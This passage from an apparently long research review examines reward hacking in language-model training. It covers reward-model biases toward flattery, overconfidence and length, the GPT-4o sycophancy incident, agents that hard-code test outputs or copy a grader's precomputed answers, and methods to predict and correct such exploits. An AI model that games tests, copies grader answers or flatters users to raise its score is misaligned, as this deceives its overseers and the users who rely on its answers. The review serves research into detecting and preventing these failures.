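Even the 8% may overstate what the ordinary policy had learned to exploit. The usual criterion only requires the target and the gold reward to rank two answers differently, which sometimes happens by chance when the answers are similar. Replacing words with synonyms gave rates of 10% and 19% on the same two sets of prompts. The stricter criterion requires an answer with a gold reward far below average, and the over-trained policy almost never produced one.

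The faults differed, as did the rates. In the synthetic setting, the over-trained policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting, which are much milder than the repeated prompts, gibberish and missing punctuation that the adversary produced against the public reward models. On this evidence, the adversary's outputs look like faults that a trained policy would not exploit, and the adversary missed the excess formatting that the policy did produce.

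That verdict is less secure than it looks, because the remark about formatting concerns the synthetic setting. For the public reward models, Bukharin and colleagues report only the success rates, so some of the over-trained policies' bad answers could also have lacked punctuation. There can't have been many, because the rates were about 20%, close to those for synonyms.

One reason for the difference may be that the adversary's answers only have to outscore the base policy's average. An ordinary policy that has trained for 240 steps probably scores well above that average, so it might lose points by dropping its punctuation. One could check this by comparing the adversary's scores with the over-trained policy's scores on the same prompts.

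The comparison also covers only policies that started from the same Llama model and trained for a modest 240 steps. A policy trained for longer with a weaker penalty might have given worse answers.

### Faults planted on purpose

A cleaner test is to build a known fault into the reward and see whether a policy learns to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a language model that grades answers against written criteria. They added half a point to the grade whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A second grader detected the feature, so they could track the grade with and without the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with four features on each of two sets of prompts, one on instruction following and one on health.

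Under this reward, adding the feature to an answer gains half a point unless it makes the answer much worse, so we can tell without a search that nearly all the highest-scoring answers have it. A perfect search would therefore have found the fault in all eight runs, but the policy exploited it in only six.

| Rewarded feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
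| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | – | Never |
| A set format | Health | – | Never |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the last two rows were too rare in those answers for the policy to learn them. That is plausible for blessings, which seldom appear except at the end of an answer to a sick person. The policy might have learned them with much more training.

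In the other six runs, the onset varied by a factor of seven although the bonus was always the same. Most of this variation follows the odds ratio, which Wang and colleagues calculated from the first 60 steps. This ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer has it. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers, so answers with it tended to score lower on the rest of the grade, and the policy took a long time to adopt it. Certain words and blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy adopted them early. Bonuses of 0.3 and 1 point gave the same relationship. The pattern makes sense, though it comes from only six runs of one small policy.

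The late faults were substantial. Training without a bonus raised the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

After the onset, faults that are harder to produce seem to spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the set format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time. The format also spread much more slowly than the others, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. A list of the highest-scoring answers would not show how hard a fault is to produce or the odds ratio, because both depend on the policy.

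A planted preference can also reach the policy in a weaker form. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes reward models trained to favor a certain kind of answer when a marked document was in the prompt. On two datasets, the preference measured 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward models but about 0.08 and 0.12 in the trained policies, or 17% to 23% as much. The paper attributes the drop to the KL penalty.

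### Length, flattery and overconfidence

Reward models trained on real preference data have faults that nobody planted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measures several such faults in five reward models. Three come from Skywork's second series, one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The tests use ordinary answers, mostly to questions with known solutions.

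To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model preferred a correct math solution to a wrong one, both with the correct solution at normal length (171 words on average) and with it padded to 477 words. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct solution much more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often, so they sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated data to remove the older bias toward long answers.

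A policy trained on a newer reward model won't necessarily write short answers. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the score of Skywork's Llama-based model still rises with length (rank correlation 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model). The direction of the bias depends on which answers are compared, so a forecast would have to use answers like those the policy writes.

To test for overconfidence, researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without this phrase to the same answer with it. When the correct answer had the phrase, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

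To test for flattery, they had the user suggest an answer and kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. The table shows how often each model then favored the user's answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
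| Allen Institute, Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on the order in which an answer lists options, and on how closely its style resembles that of particular language models. The style effect is small, with an average correlation of about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and style.

They did not test which of these biases a policy learns. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on one of the five reward models, Skywork's Llama-based model. Each run started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and lasted 600 steps, with four runs per setting. With the plain reward, the policy's expressed confidence and its accuracy on factual questions stayed at their starting levels. When the researchers subtracted points for length, the answers became shorter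 as intended, but the policy became overconfident and its factual accuracy dropped.

The preference for confident answers was therefore in the reward model all along, and the policy exploited it only after the penalty had closed off another way to gain points. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that scores on a fixed set of answers can be identical whether a correction has removed a bias or moved the pressure onto a different one. Their proof concerns benchmarks, but it should also apply to a list of extreme strings, since that is also a fixed set of answers.

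In the runs with the plain reward, the policy kept its factual accuracy, so it could not have started to write gibberish like the strings Zhang and colleagues found. Those strings are the most extreme answers known for this reward model, but they did not predict how this policy would behave.

The token search found high scores for "Subjective" and "Depends", which suggests a policy that hedges, while the pairs of factual answers suggest one that sounds too sure. These could both be right, since the questions are of different kinds, but a developer who looked only at the token search would have expected the length-penalized policy to hedge, and it did the opposite.

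Some faults of a trained policy can't be found by probing the reward model for them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests whether reward models favor answers that contain the word "AI", using 1,000 pairs of otherwise similar answers. Four public reward models tended to score the answer with the word lower. But when the same models scored a biased policy's answers for best-of-n selection, the answers with the word got higher scores on average. The likely reason is that this policy's answers with the word were better in other ways, so best-of-n favors the word even though the reward model doesn't.

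### Two faults that reached ChatGPT users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

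The tests on ordinary answers had looked good, and so had a trial with a small share of users. Each change had also looked beneficial by itself. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the model. Searching for the answers that scored highest on the thumbs-up signal alone might have turned up flattery, but it couldn't have shown that this signal would outweigh the others. That would require searching the combined reward, with the same weights as in training.

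The second fault concerned single words. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same task without them. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

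Scoring every token with the Nerdy instructions in the prompt might have caught this fault in advance, since it involves particular words. That would have been useful, because nobody would have guessed that the reward favored goblins. But a word that raises an answer's score when used in a metaphor might not score well as the whole answer. The search also wouldn't have shown how far the habit would spread. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward didn't apply, as in answers with them. OpenAI also reused some of the policy's answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit.

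### Putting a reward model's preferences into words

OpenAI researchers have also tried to describe a reward model's preferences in plain language. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. A second language model uses each rubric to pick the better answer in each pair, and the rubric gets a higher reward the more closely these choices match the reward model's. In effect, the method searches over descriptions of the reward model instead of over answers.

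The researchers applied the method to two reward models, one that learned from people similar to ChatGPT's general users and one that learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The best rubrics for the first model put relevance and concrete output above accuracy, and valued such output "even if minor inaccuracies" came with it. They also favored a confident tone and accepting the user's assumptions. The rubrics for the experts' model favored accuracy and short, direct answers. A third reward model compared the look of web pages. According to the method, it gave more weight to layout than to function, and it preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.

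Sodhi and colleagues note that training on the general users' preferences could amplify flattery, as happened with GPT-4o. The description fits that episode well, but it came almost a year later, so it isn't a forecast. Rubrics for that reward model agreed with it on about 76% of new pairs, leaving about a quarter of its choices unexplained. The method learns from ordinary pairs, so it describes typical preferences and would probably miss a string like Zhang and colleagues' gibberish. That may be an advantage for finding the faults that policies are known to exploit. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet tested whether editing a rubric changes the policy trained on it as intended.

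### Predicting when hacking begins

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts, before a training run, the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers will exploit a known fault. It uses programming problems with a loophole instead of a learned reward model. In one version, the policy can pass tests it writes itself, and in the other, it can hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

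For every training prompt, the simulator keeps three probabilities: that the policy solves the problem correctly, that it exploits the loophole, and that it does something else. It estimates their starting values by sampling the base policy. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes *B* from the current probabilities *S* and updates them by

$$S_{t+1}\;\propto\;\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t).$$

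The first term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the second adds new ones. Here β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both terms depend on the whole batch, so a successful exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. Deng and colleagues learn the two functions from a few real training runs, then simulate a new run 100 times to get a range of likely onsets.

They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy and used it to predict the median onset in eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Onsets vary so much from run to run that the median of five real runs was off by 23.5% when compared with five others of the same setup. The predicted order of the eight setups matched the real order well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. In one setup, both the simulator and the comparison between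 real runs had zero error, probably because no run reached the onset and all were assigned the final step by default. Without that setup, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The starting policy alone would not have been enough to predict the onset. In one comparison, the policy that exploited the loophole more often before training took longer to reach the onset. The same starting policy also reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Suppose a policy exploits a loophole in 1% of its answers to a problem. The chance of seeing at least one exploit is 15% with 16 answers and 47% with 64. More samples therefore give training more chances to reinforce the exploit, and in the experiments they made the onset earlier. Starting with the easy problems also made it earlier, perhaps because correct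 solutions then became scarce toward the end and competed less with the exploits.

A shortcut can also take over even if another was more common at the start. In the version with visible examples, plainly wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated.

SimHack predicts when a fault will spread, but researchers must already know the exploit, have a way to detect it, and have a few runs in which they can watch it develop. A search for extremes might turn up candidate exploits, which a developer could then count in the base policy's answers and track in small training runs. Nobody has reported trying this with a learned reward model.

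### Loopholes in tests and tools

Some tasks have no learned score to search. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents that could run programs and edit files. In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 looked through the folders, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grading program, and copied them.

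Searching for the highest score doesn't help here, because an honest solution and a copied one both pass and tie for the top score. The results suggest that which one the agent finds first depends heavily on how hard the honest solution is to reach. Harder versions of the tasks had the same loopholes, but an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploits became more common in all 13 models, rising from 0% to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

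Training matters too. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but far less reinforcement learning, and its rate was 0.6%. Their later training also differs in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Inspecting the environment and closing its loopholes with stricter checks and restricted file access cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss in completed tasks.

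### Early warning or artifact

One view is that the extremes predict what policies will eventually exploit. Training raises the score, so the highest-scoring answers show where training leads if it continues long enough. A policy that doesn't produce them now may do so with more samples, a weaker penalty or a reference point that developers keep resetting. Bukharin and colleagues also found that adding the adversary's answers to a reward model's training data lets policies train for longer before they deteriorate, which suggests that those answers are related to what policies exploit.

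The opposite view is that the extremes are artifacts of the search. No policy writes them, so studying them teaches a developer about the reward model but nothing about training. The over-trained policies support this view, as does the policy that kept its factual accuracy when trained on a reward model known to score gibberish highly.

Each view is right about some of the answers that searches have found. Whether a trained policy exploits an answer seems to depend mostly on two properties. The base policy has to write the answer, or a milder version of it, often enough for training to sample it. The milder version also has to score higher than an ordinary answer, so that each step toward the extreme increases the reward.

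| High-scoring answers found by a search | Does the base policy write anything like them? | Do milder versions score higher? | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' strings of 2,048 tokens | Practically never | No, pieces of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's answers | Artifact |
| Text without punctuation | Seldom, but it can | Unknown | Possible warning |
| Words in bold | Often | Yes, at least for one-word answers | Warning |

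The KL penalty makes the first row look even safer. Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02, so the strings' 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers would offset the penalty for a divergence of 1,300 nats. Spread over 2,048 tokens, that is about 0.6 nats per token, while a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 adds 11.8. Repetition reduces a string's divergence, and their training algorithm rescales the scores, so this is only a rough guide.

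The second row depends on whether the policy can still raise its score by giving better answers. While it can, a crude exploit with a middling score offers little advantage. Once those gains run out, or the prompts become too hard, the same exploit may be the easiest way to score higher. Thaman found this effect in agents given harder tasks, and it probably occurs with learned rewards too.

A developer who wants to predict what a trained policy will exploit should therefore search among answers that the policy can write. Best-of-n with a large *n* does this, because it samples every candidate from the base policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking a corrected reward model with best-of-n or a short training run, from at least two starting policies, while tracking length, confidence and flattery along with accuracy. These checks find less extreme answers than a search over all strings,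 and they can still miss a fault that only appears late in training, such as self-praise, which appeared after more than 450 steps.

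## Whether correcting the extremes reduces reward hacking

If policies exploit the same faults that searches find, removing those faults from a reward model should let a policy train for longer before its answers get worse. To check this, researchers have to train policies on both the original and the corrected reward model, which not every study does. *HARVE* (2026), for example, edits the part of a reward model that turns its internal state into a score and tests the edited model, but trains no policies on it.

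Even a longer run wouldn't prove that the correction worked for the expected reason. Bukharin and colleagues compared their adversary with over-trained policies, which seldom gave answers as bad as the adversary's. If correcting the adversary's faults still delays hacking, the two kinds of fault may share a cause, or the extra training may help more generally.

### Retraining on the adversary's answers

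Bukharin and colleagues turn each successful attack into a preference pair. The rejected answer is the adversary's, and the preferred answer is one from the base policy that scores above that policy's average. Nobody has to label these pairs, because the adversary's answers are almost always worse. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, attack it, and add pairs from the new successful attacks to the data. The attack no longer works after two rounds of this.

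They then trained policies on real preference data, starting both the policies and the reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Policies trained with the corrected reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the original. In the synthetic setting, the correction raised the peak gold reward only slightly. A developer who could stop training at the right moment would therefore gain little from it. But developers can't observe the gold reward, so a later decline gives them more room for error.

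The RewardBench score rose only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0. A developer comparing the two reward models on this benchmark would have no reason to expect one to withstand two or three times as much training as the other.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. The method also triples the GPU time, from 224 to 672 hours. Most of the increase comes from training two adversaries, each of which takes as long as training the final policy.

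### Training against several attacks at once

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) correct a reward model while they train it. At each step, they alter an answer *y* slightly to get a new version *y*′ and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

An alteration adds 0.25*w* to the loss if it raises the score by half a point, and nothing if it lowers the score. The alterations are simple edits to characters and words, token swaps chosen with gradients, and unrelated sentences inserted into the answer. A fourth method shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the loss and also trains on the shifted version.

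The researchers combined all four methods and attacked the resulting 3-billion-parameter reward model. In most of the attacks, they tried to raise the scores of 300 rejected answers above those of the preferred ones, with up to 512 steps per answer. The average step count in the table includes failed attempts as 512 steps.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
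|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

The last row uses a different criterion and gives the share of cases in which an unrelated sentence raised a good answer's score by any amount.

The training helped least against word swaps proposed by a language model. That is a bad sign for reducing reward hacking, because these swaps produce much more readable text than the other two kinds of edit and so come closer to what a policy might write. Some of the successful swaps may be harmless, though, since a sensible replacement word can improve an answer.

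Tamber and colleagues also measured whether training against one attack protects against others. They trained reward models at several strengths and correlated the training strength with the number of edits an attack needed. When they trained on gradient-guided swaps, the correlation was 0.87 for the same kind of attack, 0.91 for simple edits and 0.72 for swaps proposed by a language model. Training with shifted embeddings transferred less well, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.40, and didn't help against inserted sentences.

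These correlations measure how steadily robustness rises with training strength, not how much it rises. Even after the strongest training on gradient-guided swaps, the language model's swaps still succeeded 90% of the time, although they needed an average of 140 steps instead of 49.

A weak attack can make a correction look much more effective than it is. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a document-search model they had trained to resist simple edits. An attack limited to about 8,000 scores per text succeeded 72% of the time before the training and 9% after it. With a limit of about 131,000 scores, it succeeded 99.7% of the time before and 78% after. Similarly, the attack by Bukharin and colleagues stopped working after two rounds, but a longer or different attack might still succeed.

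Larger reward models do not necessarily resist attack better either. Among three of Skywork's second-series models, gradient-guided swaps succeeded in 86% of attempts against the 1-billion-parameter model, 68% against the 3-billion-parameter model and 88% against the 8-billion-parameter model, which topped RewardBench 2.

### Policies trained on the corrected models

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies using ordinary and corrected reward models of the same size. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to compare the policies' answers to about 1,800 prompts. With β = 0.01, the policy trained with the corrected reward model won about 46% of the comparisons and lost about 43%, and the rest were ties. With β = 0.02, it won about 46% and lost 39% to 40%. The differences are small but statistically significant.

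The policies trained on corrected reward models also had a lower KL divergence per token. This is consistent with less hacking, but a policy can also drift less because it has learned less. The judge's preference for these policies makes that second explanation less likely. The experiment shows that correction gives somewhat better policies, but not that it prevents a collapse, because no policy ended up worse than its starting point. The judge preferred even the policy trained on the ordinary reward model to the untrained policy, by 55.5% to 39.2% at β = 0.01.

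Benchmark accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy quality. The strongest correction left the reward model's RewardBench 2 score unchanged at 70.3, but the resulting policy was better.

### Detecting exploits during training

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its scores as the policy trains. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, uses a classifier that estimates whether an answer is good or an exploit. The classifier's examples of good answers are preferred answers from the preference data, and its examples of exploits come from a policy trained to hack the reward model.

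Some of the hacking policy's answers are good, so the researchers need a way to select the exploits. They calculate

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

*G* measures how far a new answer outscores the preferred answer, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. *C* compares directions in the reward model's internal state. It is close to 1 if the new answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the new answer 4, *G* is 2. With *C* = 0.9, *S* is 0.2, and the new answer is probably just very good. With *C* = 0.1, *S* is 1.8, which suggests that the new answer got its high score in an unusual way.

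During training of the final policy, each score is multiplied by the classifier's estimate raised to a power of 2 or 3. Among high-scoring answers, the estimate averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. At those averages, a power of 2 would reduce a score of 0.9 to 0.71 for a genuine answer and 0.04 for an exploit. This works only if scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 raises it, so a developer may have to shift the scores first.

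The table shows results for policies based on Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of numbers shows how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The last column shows the share of programs that gamed their tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Gave in to the user | Length of summaries (tokens) | Gamed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
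| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model corrected with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacking policy's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Classifier trained on random negative examples | 49.2% | 238 | 39.6% |
| Full method | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the hacking policy's answers reduced reward hacking, but less than using the classifier did. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The full method also preserved helpfulness better. Its policy scored 78.6, compared with 70.4 for the policy trained with the retrained reward model.

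The classifier in the row for random negative examples could hardly tell exploits from genuine answers. It still improved on PPO with a KL penalty, but only by about a sixth to a quarter as much as the full method. So most of the gain depended on training the classifier on suitable exploits, though the same may not be true of retraining a reward model.

### Faults that spread between tasks

Beigi and colleagues found that hacking can carry over from one task to another. After training only on code, their hacking policy gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% at the start, although nothing had rewarded it for doing so. If faults are connected like this, correcting one could also reduce another that no search has found. This could explain how an adversary's strange answers help against the milder faults of ordinary policies.

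The classifiers transferred less evenly. A classifier that guessed would rate a random genuine answer above a random exploit 50% of the time. Classifiers trained on giving in to users and tested on length, or the reverse, did so 75% to 77% of the time. The rate was only 55% to 62% for transfer between either of these faults and gaming tests. An adversary that finds one kind of fault may therefore give little protection against a very different kind.

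### Correcting faults that a policy has actually used

A more direct way to correct the right faults is to let a policy hack the reward model first, then retrain the reward model on what the policy did. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried this with a policy that acts as a counselor and a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising, while the policy's results on a separate counseling benchmark rose and then fell.

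A language model had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once. The researchers made about 15,000 preference pairs in which only the rejected reply had one of these habits, and added them to about 30,000 original pairs. The new reward model had almost the same accuracy on test pairs as the old one (78.61% compared with 78.48%). A policy trained with the new model still improved on the benchmark and then declined, while its reward kept rising.

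Baldo and colleagues report that the new exploits were mostly different from the old ones, though both lists include stacked questions and long restatements of what the patient said. The new list also includes curt replies such as "Night." Many of the old exploits had made replies longer, so the retraining may have pushed the reward model too far toward brevity.

This result is consistent with the longer runs that Bukharin and colleagues saw, because a correction can delay hacking without preventing it. But it shows that correcting faults known to matter isn't enough if the policy can find others.

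Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that change during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers and may add one new habit to a list. Another language model checks every answer against the list, and the policy loses half a point for each habit found. Late in training, the penalties raised the average benchmark score from 3.39 to 3.84 for counseling and from 56.0 to 60.8 for creative writing. Without them, almost every story the policy wrote ended up containing the word "galactic". The method can only respond to habits that have already appeared, so it doesn't replace a search before training.

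### Specific corrections or general regularization

Extra training data can help even if nobody has searched for the reward model's faults. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds pairs in which the rejected answer is a good answer to a different prompt. If preferred answers in the original data tend to be longer, a reward model can lower its loss by favoring length. In the new pairs, length and formatting are not reliable clues, so the reward model's score has to depend on whether an answer fits the prompt. The method also adds pairs in which both answers were written for other prompts, and labels them as ties.

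This raised the RewardBench score from 80.6 to 84.2, a bigger gain than Adv-RM's. Policies trained with DPO on the new reward model's choices wrote shorter answers, and their length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33% to 52%. The uncorrected rate rose only from 41% to 43%, so the main benefit may have been removing a bias toward long answers.

Bukharin and colleagues found training on mismatched answers to be "quite a strong baseline", although policies trained with Adv-RM were still more stable. Yet none of the mismatched answers succeeded as attacks on their synthetic reward model. Training on answers that rarely fool a reward model can evidently still make it safer to optimize against. Some of Adv-RM's benefit could come from the same general effect, known as regularization.

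A pair barely changes the reward model if the model already orders it correctly by a wide margin, so not every kind of extra text would have this effect. If the rejected answer were random tokens, which scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the pair would have less than a billionth of the maximum influence. The optimized gibberish that their search found outscored GPT-5's answers, so a pair with it as the rejected answer would have almost the maximum influence. Liu and colleagues also filtered their mismatched answers, keeping only the pairs that their first reward model had clearly misjudged.

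The judges are another source of doubt. Bukharin and colleagues used two language models and a large reward model to evaluate the policies trained on real data. One of the language models, Llama 405B, had missed many of the adversary's bad answers that people caught. Such a judge could make an ordinary policy look good for too long, which would understate the benefit of correction. It could also overrate some new behavior that the corrected reward model rewards, which would overstate the benefit.

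A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would make three corrected versions of one reward model, adding 1,000 preference pairs to the training data of each. The rejected answers would be written by an adversary for the first version, be answers to other prompts for the second, and come from an over-trained policy for the third. The original reward model should misjudge all three sets about equally, so that no set has more influence just because its pairs are harder. The researchers would then train several policies against each version and against the original, and people would compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote them.

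If the first two versions delayed hacking equally, the search would have contributed only difficult examples. If the adversary's answers worked better, the next step would be to check whether policies trained on the original reward model exploit the faults the adversary found. If they do, that would suggest the correction helped by removing those faults. If they don't, the faults they do exploit would more likely share a cause with the ones the adversary found.
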